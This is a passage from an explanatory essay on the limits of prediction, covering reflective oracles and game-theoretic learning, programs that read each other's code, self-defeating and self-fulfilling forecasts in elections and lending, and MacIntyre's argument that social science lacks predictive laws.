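The theorem also doesn't cover the drivers in the lane, who have definite best choices that slight changes in payoffs don't affect. Foster and Young extend their result to any finite game whose payoffs undergo normally distributed changes, but prove only that prediction fails there with positive probability. Normally distributed changes can be arbitrarily large, so they could turn any game into one like matching pennies, though the chance of this may be tiny if the changes are usually small.

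### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced *reflective* oracles, which can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. Each query asks whether the probability that a given machine outputs 1 is greater than some number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

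This last rule lets the oracle handle contrary agents. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half, so the rule allows a random answer.

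Two players of matching pennies can use the oracle to find out which face has the higher expected payoff. Suppose its answers led A to play heads 60 per cent of the time. Tails would then be better for B, so the oracle would lead B to play tails every time. That would make tails better for A, so A would play tails every time too, which contradicts the 60 per cent. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if they lead both players to play heads and tails equally often. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

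No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one. The program chooses rough answers to the first few questions and runs the machines those questions are about for a limited number of steps to look for contradictions. It then adds questions, steps and decimal places, and goes back to change earlier answers if it can't extend them without a contradiction. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any stage.

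Leike and colleagues used these oracles to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a machine can carry out with the help of a given reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. A player can give every strategy in the set positive probability and still have a best response that belongs to the set. Ordinary programs have no such set, because Solomonoff's combination of all computable forecasters is not computable. This is because some programs get stuck, and the oracle solves the problem by supplying the missing probabilities.

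The construction doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because it doesn't satisfy all their assumptions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains which ones fail. Nachbar's last condition requires every random strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the set. But one of the random strategies queries the oracle on day *t* about what the *t*th machine is likely to do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore makes a choice on some day that this random strategy would never make. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs from a continuous range, but this construction has only countably many possible payoffs. The oracle's answers also influence the players' forecasts enough to make the two faces exactly equal in value.

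Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, say that it did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. They provide a proof for repeated games known to the players. In matching pennies, their players end up choosing at random even though the definition of rationality does not require it.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough for them to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules. A repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails forever, while B always plays heads and so wins only a third of the time. B could exploit A's pattern, but B believes that playing anything other than heads would very probably mean winning nothing from then on. A has a similar fear about leaving its pattern. Each learns to predict what happens but never tests the belief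 that keeps it from doing better.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start unaware that other players exist.

All these results assume that every player consults the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because different oracles can select different equilibria. In the narrow lane, one oracle may lead both drivers to keep left and another may lead both to keep right, so drivers with different oracles could collide. The shared oracle therefore provides the kind of coordination before play that Nachbar thought necessary. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that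 it may be reasonable for people who share a culture.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that predict their own future actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent can use what it learns about itself to predict similar agents, such as other AI systems built from the same underlying model.

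Suppose two identical copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does. An agent that predicts itself may instead treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and therefore cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. The prediction that both copies will choose the same action is sound if they run the same program on the same input without randomness.

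Meulemans and colleagues proved that if such agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, each agent's behaviour eventually comes close to a best response to its own beliefs. They too use a reflective oracle to construct beliefs that satisfy this condition, but here the beliefs are about whole universes that include the agent.

### Programs that read each other's code

Some programs can predict each other without an oracle because their designers made them easy to predict. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that compares the text of the two programs, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the opponent's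 program would then defect. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can easily compare its text with an opponent's, which avoids the halting problem. But it defects against any opponent whose text differs by even a single space, including one that would behave the same way. Rice's theorem rules out a general fix, since no program can decide for every text whether it computes the same thing as another.

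A program can recognise a wider range of cooperative opponents by running them, provided that the runs eventually stop. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to ensure this. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against his, and copies that move. If two such programs meet, each run may start another, but the chain ends after about twenty runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95 per cent of the time.

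In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues used proofs instead of simulation. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof in formal arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system of arithmetic can prove the statement "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

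The two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. They don't need a method for predicting every opponent, because FairBot defects if no proof exists that its opponent will cooperate. A practical version has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if their search limits are large enough.

These designs work because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In matching pennies, if B proved that A would play heads, B would play tails, so A would do better with a program whose move nobody could prove in advance.

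## Can a prediction come true once the people it concerns have heard it?

Unlike players of matching pennies, who never hear their opponent's forecast, voters, investors and farmers often hear forecasts about themselves and may change their plans as a result. If an agent always does something other than what it hears predicted, any definite forecast of its action will be wrong once the agent hears it. But if many people react, and their combined reaction changes gradually as the forecast changes, then some forecast, called a fixed point, will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it.

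### One contrary agent

Suppose Dana's colleagues tell her every morning what they expect her to order for lunch, and she enjoys proving them wrong. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) gave a condition for such contrariness, which is that surprising the predictor must be worth more to the agent than the difference between her best and worst options. If Dana's favourite dish, soup, is worth 10 points to her, the worst dish 6 and a surprise 5, then every dish her colleagues didn't name is worth at least 11, and she will never order the one they did. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because she will defeat every forecast as long as the surprise is worth more than the gap between her favourite dish and her second choice.

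Her colleagues can still make weaker predictions. If they have told her she will order soup, they can be sure she won't, but on a menu of twenty dishes this leaves nineteen possibilities. As Scriven points out, an agent with *n* options can prove at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong. If twenty colleagues each name a different dish, one of them will be right.

Some critics replied that if we knew everything about a person, the person would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment that anyone can repeat. A predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor could also only have said left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what it would have said. After ten rounds, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that Scriven has never contradicted what the all-knowing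 predictor would have said. He adds that it is easy to program a computer to do the same.

### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine obeying the laws of classical physics could not completely predict its own future. A machine that writes a full description of itself must also describe the part of its memory that holds the description. Writing the description changes that part, so the description is always slightly out of date.

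Another of Popper's arguments used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a machine cannot work out today whether it will be able to answer a question tomorrow about the consistency of all the information it holds by then. But an engineer could build a machine that predictably responds to all such questions with an error message.

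These arguments rule out complete self-prediction, but not the ordinary kind, such as knowing what one will order before reading the menu. (MacIntyre later gave a different argument, about decisions that a person has not yet made.)

In *Man as a Mechanism*, the brain researcher MacKay (1960) considered a scientist who can see everything in a person's brain and writes a description for that person to read. If the scientist describes the person's breathing rate, the excitement of reading about it may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this by writing down the rate the person will have after reading. According to MacKay, the scientist cannot make such an allowance when describing the part of the brain that will store the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description wrong.

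MacKay concluded that such a description is not "the truth" even before the person sees it, because the truth is what anyone would be right to believe. This conclusion is too strong, since "Dana has no idea that her colleagues are planning a party for her" can be true even though it would become false if she believed it. The facts are the same for everyone, even though her colleagues are right to believe the sentence and she would be wrong to.

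The argument also covers less than MacKay wanted. He was defending the reality of human decisions, but the scientist can predict a decision without describing the brain in detail. If Dana doesn't mind being predictable, her colleagues can tell her that she will order soup, and she will order it. This prediction can allow for its own effect, like the one about breathing.

### Can predictor and agent both finish in time?

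Scriven wanted to show that a contrary agent is unpredictable even if the predictor says nothing. Suppose Dana knows all the information that the predictor has about her, and has time to work out what it implies about her choice. If it implied that she would order soup, she would order something else. So, Scriven argued, the information implies either a false prediction or none. Expecting this and reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because Dana can copy that step too. He concluded that psychologists will never know enough to predict all the behaviour of other psychologists.

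In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that this argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and Dana can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor has enough to finish the prediction, and Dana can defy the prediction only if she has enough to copy the predictor's calculation. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does.

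The two requirements can conflict. Suppose the predictor and Dana each have to follow the other's reasoning to its end, and that doing so takes at least one more step than the other takes. They can't both succeed, because each would have to take more steps than the other. If the predictor can perform a million steps and Dana a thousand, the predictor finishes, Dana doesn't, and the prediction is correct. If these limits are swapped, the predictor doesn't finish and has to guess.

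Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that the predictor and the agent could both finish their calculations. If they did, a perfect calculation from complete and correct information would give a false result, and Lewis and Richardson took this as a good reason to reject the premise that both can finish. They did accept that for every possible predictor there is some possible agent it cannot predict. As with the diagonal argument, this agent may differ from one predictor to the next, whereas Scriven needed a single agent that no possible predictor could predict.

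Scriven could have supposed instead that Dana has no limit and chooses only after she has finished calculating. But then the predictor could have no limit either, and each would wait for the other without ever finishing. Lewis and Richardson were willing to suppose an agent with any limit, however high, but not one that calculates forever.

Scriven's conclusion about what the information implies is doubtful for a related reason. Facts can determine what Dana will do even if neither she nor the predictor can work it out. Suppose the predictor writes "soup" whenever it runs out of time, and Dana always sees what it writes. An observer who knows this and takes no part in the exchange can correctly infer that she will order something other than soup.

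Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write a contrary agent as a program like CONTRARY. They argue from this that free will cannot be computed and must come from a part of the mind that physics cannot reach directly. But because their agent is a program, we could run it on an ordinary computer if someone gave us the predictor, so its contrariness is no evidence of anything beyond computation.

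### Sealed predictions

The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that a predictor can avoid the paradox and still prove it was right. Dana's colleagues can seal their prediction in an envelope and let her open it after lunch. They could also send her a cryptographic commitment, an encoded message that she cannot read until they give her the key and that they cannot change after sending. Aaronson thinks that if the predictions were reliably right, seeing them afterwards would probably change her view of herself as much as hearing them in advance.

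The envelope keeps Dana from reading the prediction, but she might still calculate it herself. To prevent that, her colleagues need either a fact she doesn't know or more computing power than she has. According to Aaronson, they need only slightly more power, because one program can imitate another with little slowdown.

Dana's best defence against a sealed prediction is to choose at random, but people seem to find this hard to do unaided. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked, and it predicted each key from what the person had usually pressed after the same few letters. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time, whereas it would have averaged 50 per cent against coin flips. This suggests that Scriven was wrong to think people could easily invent a mental procedure no more predictable than a roulette wheel.

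### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Oskar Morgenstern doubted that economists could ever publish correct forecasts, since people would react to them. Two papers from 1954 showed that such reactions don't rule out a correct forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about votes in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. A bandwagon effect is a gain in votes for the candidate a forecast shows ahead, and an underdog effect is a gain for the one behind.

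Let *p* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and let V(*p*) be the share the candidate gets after voters have read it. The forecast is correct if V(*p*) = *p*. Suppose V is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Then V(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when the forecast is 0, because the vote cannot be lower, and at most zero when the forecast is 100 per cent, because the vote cannot be higher. A continuous quantity cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so at least one forecast is correct. With more than two candidates, the same conclusion follows from L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous rule for moving the points of a triangle, or of a similar solid shape, within that shape leaves at least one point where it was.

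For example, suppose that a candidate would get 55 per cent if the forecast were a tie, and that each extra point in the forecast costs the candidate a fifth of a point:

V(*p*) = 0.55 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5).

If a pollster publishes 55 per cent, the vote will be 54 per cent and the forecast will be wrong. A correct forecast *p* must equal the vote that follows its publication, so *p* = 0.55 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5). This gives 1.2*p* = 0.65, so *p* is about 54.2 per cent. If the pollster publishes that figure, it will come true.

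Voters who know that the pollster has adjusted the forecast to account for how people respond to it have no reason to disregard the forecast, because it gives the result they should expect.

There may be more than one fixed point. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a rumour that a sound bank was about to fail could make it fail by leading its customers to withdraw their money. If they hear that the bank is safe, they leave their money in it and the bank survives. Either forecast comes true if people believe it, so an influential forecaster can partly determine which outcome occurs.

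### Reactions that jump

The proof fails if V jumps. Suppose some supporters desert a candidate as soon as a forecast shows him winning, so that

V(*p*) = 0.6 if *p* is at most 0.5, and V(*p*) = 0.4 otherwise.

Suppose a candidate gets 60 per cent of the vote if the pollster publishes a forecast of 50 per cent or less, and 40 per cent if the forecast is higher. Then every possible forecast is wrong by at least ten percentage points, and the pollster never predicts the right winner.

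Scriven used this kind of case against Simon. He argued that a jump at exactly 50 per cent is plausible because the predicted winner changes at that point. Some voters may want a candidate to have visible support without wanting him to win. But the jump has to be large enough to prevent every forecast from coming true. If the deserters made up only 5 per cent of the electorate instead of 20, V would be 55 per cent for every forecast above 50, so a forecast of 55 would come true.

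In practice, a very steep reaction is almost as bad as a jump. Suppose the vote falls smoothly from 60 to 40 per cent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51. A forecast of exactly 50 per cent will then be correct. But a forecast a tenth of a point too high will lower the vote by a whole point, and no pollster can measure opinion to within a tenth of a point.

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that a theorem about continuous quantities doesn't apply to real votes, because an electorate has a finite number of voters and a candidate's share can only move in steps. Simon replied the same year that continuity is an approximation of the kind scientists use all the time.

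The approximation is easy to check for this theorem. Suppose there are 10,000 voters, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than three votes. The result minus the forecast is zero or positive for the lowest forecast, zero or negative for the highest, and changes by at most four votes at each step. Where the sign changes, one of the two neighbouring forecasts must therefore be within two votes of its result. Aubert was right that an exactly correct forecast may not exist, but a forecast within two votes is accurate enough for an election.

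It is a different matter whether real voters react gradually. No theorem can settle that.

### Why the forecaster still has to know V

The theorem says that a correct forecast exists but not what it is. To find it, the pollster needs to know how the vote would turn out for different forecasts. If the same election could take place ten times, the pollster could find the fixed point to within a tenth of a point, by publishing 50 per cent, seeing whether the vote was higher or lower, and halving the remaining range each time. A real election happens once, after one set of published forecasts, and reveals at most one point on the curve. V may also be different at the next election, especially if voters learn how pollsters adjust their figures. (Economists know a similar problem with models of economic policy as the Lucas critique.)

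Scriven noted that Simon's forecaster knows two things that the voters don't, how they would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. He thought the second was only a little harder to learn than the first. That seems optimistic, since an ordinary poll can measure the first but only experiments or many past elections can reveal the second. He also argued that a single rich and contrary voter could pay for the same research and foil the prediction. One voter can spoil a forecast of the exact count, but would have to influence a great many others to move a national result by a whole point.

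If reactions are weak, the pollster can be nearly right without knowing V. In the example with a slope of −0.2, a pollster who ignored the reaction and published 55 per cent would be off by one point. One who guessed a slope of −0.3 would publish about 53.8 and be off by about 0.4 of a point. Polls often miss by more than that for other reasons.

### Do election forecasts change elections?

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of forecasts on turnout. In *Projecting Confidence*, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) compared presenting the same race as an expected share of the vote and as a probability of winning. A candidate expected to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a chance of winning well over 80 per cent, and some people confuse the two numbers. Participants who saw probabilities were more certain who would win. In a simulated election played for money,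 forecasts of a near-certain result made players less likely to vote. In survey data from the 2016 American presidential election, people who expected one candidate to win easily were also less likely to report voting, but they may have differed in other ways from those who expected a close race.

France provides stronger evidence. Until a reform in 2005, voters in some overseas territories voted after the media had reported exit polls from the mainland. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Rebecca Morton, Daniel Muller, Lionel Page and Benno Torgler (2015) compared these territories before and after the reform. They estimated that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who voted more likely to choose the expected winner. But these voters knew the result almost for certain, and voters who see ordinary polls don't.

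Field experiments with ordinary polls have found much smaller effects. In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues sent American voters polls that showed a race for governor as either close or not close. The polls changed what people believed about the race but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. But Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2024) found that close polls before Swiss referendums raised turnout, and raised it more where newspapers gave the polls more coverage.

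A forecast of vote shares can have a large effect on turnout and still be right. If it keeps the same proportion of each side's supporters at home, V doesn't change. Westwood and colleagues suspected that confident forecasts mainly discourage supporters of the candidate who is ahead, which would make V slope downwards. The evidence doesn't yet show how steep the slope is in real elections.

### Random choice restores a fixed point

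A forecast to a contrary agent can also be correct if it states a probability. Suppose Dana, when told she will order soup with probability *p*, uses a random device to order it with probability 1 − *p*. A forecast of 50 per cent is then exactly right. The same idea allowed a reflective oracle to answer questions about machines that did the opposite of its answers.

*Computational Theory of Biological Function I* (Maimon, 2018), a paper on molecular biology, proves a general version in an appendix. A program called SPITE can run a predictor any number of times before producing its own output. The predictor guesses at random, and it succeeds if its guesses have the same probabilities as SPITE's outputs. Suppose SPITE runs the predictor twice and outputs 1 if both guesses are 0, and 0 otherwise. If the predictor guesses 1 with probability *p*, SPITE outputs 1 with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.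 The predictor succeeds when these two probabilities are equal, which happens when *p* is about 0.382.

Maimon shows that if SPITE is certain to stop eventually, its probabilities depend continuously on the predictor's, so by Brouwer's theorem there is some predictor whose probabilities match SPITE's. Even then, in the example, a predictor that makes a fresh guess about each output is right only about 53 per cent of the time.

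SPITE can do better if it analyses the predictor's program instead of just running it. Like the agents in Legg's proof, it can then work out which guess is more likely and output the other one. But Maimon's method tries the program with every possible string of random bits, so if the predictor takes N steps, SPITE needs about N2<sup>N</sup>. For a predictor that takes sixty steps, a machine performing a billion steps a second would need more than two thousand years.

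The online post *Fixed points and free will* applies the continuity argument to people. To defy every probability forecast, an agent could pick one action for certain when the forecast was close to even and choose at random when it was far from even, but its behaviour would have to jump somewhere between the two. According to the post, physics as we understand it seems to contain no true jumps. Even a transistor, which textbooks often treat as an on-off switch, responds continuously to voltage. So if people are physical systems of this kind, there is always some forecast that they cannot defy.

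A forecast that stays correct after Dana hears it may be of little use. Suppose her probability of ordering soup falls continuously from 100 to 0 per cent as the forecast rises from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent. The only correct forecast is then 50 per cent, which is no more informative than a coin toss. If her colleagues have to predict either "soup" or "not soup", the argument doesn't apply, because there is no continuous range of forecasts between the two.

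### Performative prediction

Some forecasters can learn how people react because they publish forecasts repeatedly. A bank, for example, estimates each applicant's risk of default, sets interest rates accordingly, sees who defaults, and updates its model on the new data. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this process in *Performative Prediction*, whose title is their term for prediction that influences what it predicts.

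They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that appear once people have reacted to it. This is a fixed point for a whole model instead of a single number. The simplest way to look for one is to fit a model, use it, collect the new data, fit the model again, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves upwards around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

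For a single forecast with a penalty of half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that the vote moves by less than a point when the forecast moves by a point. The table shows what would happen if the pollster could hold the same election repeatedly and always published the previous result as the next forecast. The weak reaction is the earlier example with a slope of −0.2. The strong reaction is V(*p*) = 0.55 − 1.5(*p* − 0.5), which has a fixed point at 52 per cent.

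| Round | Weak reaction, forecast = last result | Strong reaction, forecast = last result | Strong reaction, forecast = average of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 54.2% | 67.2% | 52.1% |

With the strong reaction, a correct forecast exists, but a pollster who always publishes the last result moves further from it each time. The last column shows that also using older results can solve this. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Pedram Khorsandi and colleagues proved that the known limits on how fast refitting to the latest data converges cannot be improved, and that methods which also use earlier data can go beyond those limits.

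A stable model can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose that 5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. The bank charges more if it expects more defaults, and higher payments cause more people to default, so the actual rate is 5 per cent plus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 per cent then comes true exactly, and the bank will find no error when it checks its records, even though the forecast caused half of the defaults.

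Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to the question that Morgenstern and Simon had asked. It proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however people react to them. Accuracy here is statistical, meaning that the errors have to cancel out on average. In the example where the vote jumps from 60 to 40 per cent, no single forecast is right, but a pollster who forecast 50 per cent in half of a long series of elections and just over 50 in the other half would be right on average, although every forecast would miss by about ten points. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable, as the bank's forecast is for its borrowers.

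## Why did MacIntyre deny that social science has predictive laws?

The theorems about programs, forecasters and players do not establish how well anyone can predict a real society. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) argued that social scientists have never found a law they could use to predict behaviour, and that they should stop regarding this as a failure.

MacIntyre took up prediction in *After Virtue*, a book about morality, while examining the authority of company managers and senior officials. They claim the right to direct other people on the grounds that they know which policies will produce which results. MacIntyre argued that this claim could be justified only if they had a stock of law-like generalisations. A law-like generalisation has a definite scope and also covers what would happen in cases nobody has observed. Kepler's second law of planetary motion, for example, describes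 how the known planets move and how another planet would move if there were one.

The hope of finding predictive laws of human behaviour goes back to Enlightenment thinkers who admired Newton's physics. Nineteenth-century reformers then urged governments to become scientific, and governments, followed by companies, hired people who said they had the necessary expertise. But MacIntyre thought that no social scientist had discovered a law-like generalisation. One failed candidate, from the sociologist George Homans, was roughly that group members who frequently interact come to like each other, and therefore interact more. Colleagues who work together every day and still dislike each other are a counterexample.

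MacIntyre rejected the explanation that the social sciences lack laws because they are still young, replying that they are as old as the natural sciences. He thought they had real achievements, which people overlooked because they were expecting laws.

### Four findings that are not laws

He gave four examples of social generalisations based on distinguished research.

- James Davies (1962) found that revolutions occur when a period of rising and partly satisfied expectations is followed by a setback, while expectations go on rising.
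- The architect Oscar Newman found in the early 1970s that the crime rate in high-rise buildings increases with height up to thirteen floors and then levels off.
- The sociologist Egon Bittner (1970) found that police work embodies a different understanding of what the law means from the one found in courts and among lawyers.
- Rosalind and Ivo Feierabend (1966) found that the most and least modernised societies are the most stable, and that those in between are the most prone to political violence.

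These generalisations share three features that laws of physics lack. First, researchers continue to accept them despite known counterexamples. The historian Walter Laqueur pointed out that the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Chinese revolution of 1949 don't fit Davies's pattern, and that political violence in Latin America doesn't fit the Feierabends'. MacIntyre says that all four generalisations have recognised counterexamples, but he names none for Newman's or Bittner's. It is hard to see what single case could refute Bittner's, since it compares two outlooks.

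Social scientists also don't state the scope of their generalisations. The equations relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas fail at very low temperatures and very high pressures, and physicists can say exactly how low and how high. Nobody has said how long the good years must last for Davies's pattern to apply, or how sharp the setback must be.

Finally, the generalisations don't determine what would happen in hypothetical cases. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas in a container that nobody has built, but we can't use Davies's generalisation to work out whether France would have had a revolution in 1789 if the previous year's harvest had been good. Greene (2018), in *Laws in the social sciences*, links this difficulty to disagreements about what a concept covers. If two historians disagree about whether a palace coup counts as a revolution, they may also disagree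 about whether a different harvest would have prevented one.

MacIntyre rejected the defence that these generalisations are only probabilistic and so should be expected to have exceptions. He argued that the probabilistic laws of physics have all the features that his four examples lack. Roberts (2004), in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences*, gives the example that any atom of uranium-238 has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within 4.5 billion years. This law covers every such atom, including any created tomorrow, and it would be refuted if half of a large sample decayed within a million years. The generalisation "Revolutions probably follow a setback" doesn't specify a probability or which societies it covers.

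MacIntyre's answer works for his own examples, but some social generalisations are more exact. An insurer's table may give the chance that a forty-year-old in a certain country will die within a year. That figure applies to a definite population, and too many deaths would show that it was wrong. The table still doesn't give the death rate that would follow an epidemic or the discovery of a new drug.

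### What happened to Newman's generalisation?

Newman's finding is the easiest of the four to check, because later researchers collected more data. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Crime and Architectural Design* (Holzman, Kudrick and Voytek, 1996) reviews the earlier studies and analyses a 1994 survey of residents of American public housing.

Newman's original data came from New York. In developments with more than 1,000 homes, robbery was about 43 per cent more common in high-rises than in lower blocks of flats, but in smaller developments it was only about 9 per cent more common. In 1980, Newman and Karen Franck studied 63 sites, most with 300 homes or fewer, and found that building size had little effect on burglary or violent crime. But their later article, *The effects of building size on personal crime and fear of crime* (1982), reported that building size does affect crime against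 people indirectly, through its effect on the residents.

Surveys of residents also give conflicting results. In a 1985 government study, 44 per cent of people in high-rises felt unsafe, compared with 34 per cent in low-rise blocks. Holzman and colleagues found the opposite in cities whose housing authorities managed between 1,250 and 3,999 homes, with 14 per cent in high-rises and 29 per cent in low-rise blocks. Under the largest authorities, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. This survey can't refute what Newman found in New York, because the analysis left out that city and the survey measured what people felt and noticed, not crime rates. It also can't test his claim about thirteen floors, because it counted every building of more than six storeys as a high-rise.

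Height probably matters mainly in very large developments, if it matters at all. Newman's generalisation has exceptions, as MacIntyre would have expected. But researchers learned more about its scope from those exceptions, much as physicists learned when the gas equations fail. MacIntyre thought nobody could ever state the scope of even the best social generalisations precisely, but we can now state the scope of Newman's a little less vaguely than in 1973.

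### What exactly is the fiction?

MacIntyre considered findings like these sound. He thought even the best social generalisations would have exceptions, because people constantly create new ones. We all want other people to be predictable so that we can make plans, but we also want to keep some of our own thoughts and intentions to ourselves. He also named four sources of unpredictability: new ideas, decisions not yet made, strategic behaviour and chance. He therefore thought a social generalisation should begin with a phrase like "Characteristically and for the most part".

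MacIntyre compared the generalisations of social science to proverbs and to the maxims of Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance political writer. Machiavelli believed that a ruler with the best available maxims could still be defeated by an exception nobody could have foreseen. After the defeat, the ruler might have no reason to abandon the maxims and no idea how to improve them.

MacIntyre applied the term "moral fiction" to managerial effectiveness, the supposed power to control social outcomes systematically by applying expert knowledge. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and A. J. Ayer had argued that statements about God seem to describe something real but only express the speaker's feelings. MacIntyre thought that appeals to managerial expertise similarly present somebody's preference as an objective finding. He suggested that when a manager's plan succeeds, it may be a coincidence, as when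 a clergyman prays for rain just before a drought happens to end.

MacIntyre accepted that there are real experts on subjects such as the biochemistry of insulin and antique furniture. He also accepted that managers' decisions have effects and can cause grave suffering. He allowed that a manager who claims only modest, specialised knowledge may have it, but he denied that such knowledge could justify the power that managers and officials have.

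### What people can predict

MacIntyre listed four things that make social life predictable.

- **Coordinated schedules.** People get up, eat and go to work at regular times, and rely on each other to do so.
- **Statistical regularities.** For example, people catch more colds in winter, and the best guide to how a British man will vote is how his best friend votes. We can use such regularities without knowing what causes them.
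- **Natural causes.** Snowstorms, plague and malnutrition limit what people can do.
- **Social causes.** In nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany, for example, a person's class largely determined their educational opportunities.

Two of MacIntyre's illustrations need correcting. To show how well people anticipate each other, he cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in Manhattan. MacIntyre reports that more than eighty out of a hundred chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling's 1960 account describes an informal sample in which a majority chose the station and nearly everyone chose noon. MacIntyre also repeated the popular belief that suicides rise sharply around Christmas. In American records, December usually has one of the lowest suicide rates of the year.

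Could somebody make society much more predictable by removing the causes of surprise? MacIntyre thought not, and gave the following argument.

1. Anyone who attempted this would need an organisation to carry it out.
2. The organisation would itself have to be largely predictable, since otherwise its effects on society would not be.
3. It would also have to be effective at a new and difficult task, in surroundings that it was trying to change.
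4. Studies of firms that had to innovate, by Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker, found that effective ones keep redefining people's jobs, let staff solve problems on their own initiative, and pass on advice more than orders. Other research found that close monitoring makes work routine and leads subordinates to spend their energy frustrating their superiors.
5. So no organisation can be both effective and wholly or largely predictable, and the project must fail.

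MacIntyre concluded that the perfectly controlled societies imagined by Aldous Huxley and George Orwell are impossible. He added that a totalitarian state may still last a terribly long time before its rigidity helps defeat it.

The strength of the argument depends on how detailed the prediction is. A hospital's staff may solve problems in ways nobody could have predicted while the hospital still treats about the same number of patients every week. Predicting that number doesn't require knowing which nurse will find a way round a broken lift. The studies also concerned firms in changing conditions, and Burns and Stalker thought that rigid hierarchies could work well in stable ones. The studies support the claim that an innovative organisation can't plan every employee's day, but they don't establish that its overall results must be unpredictable.

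### Beliefs, interpretation and missing facts

Other philosophers and economists have argued for similar conclusions, but they locate the obstacle in different places.

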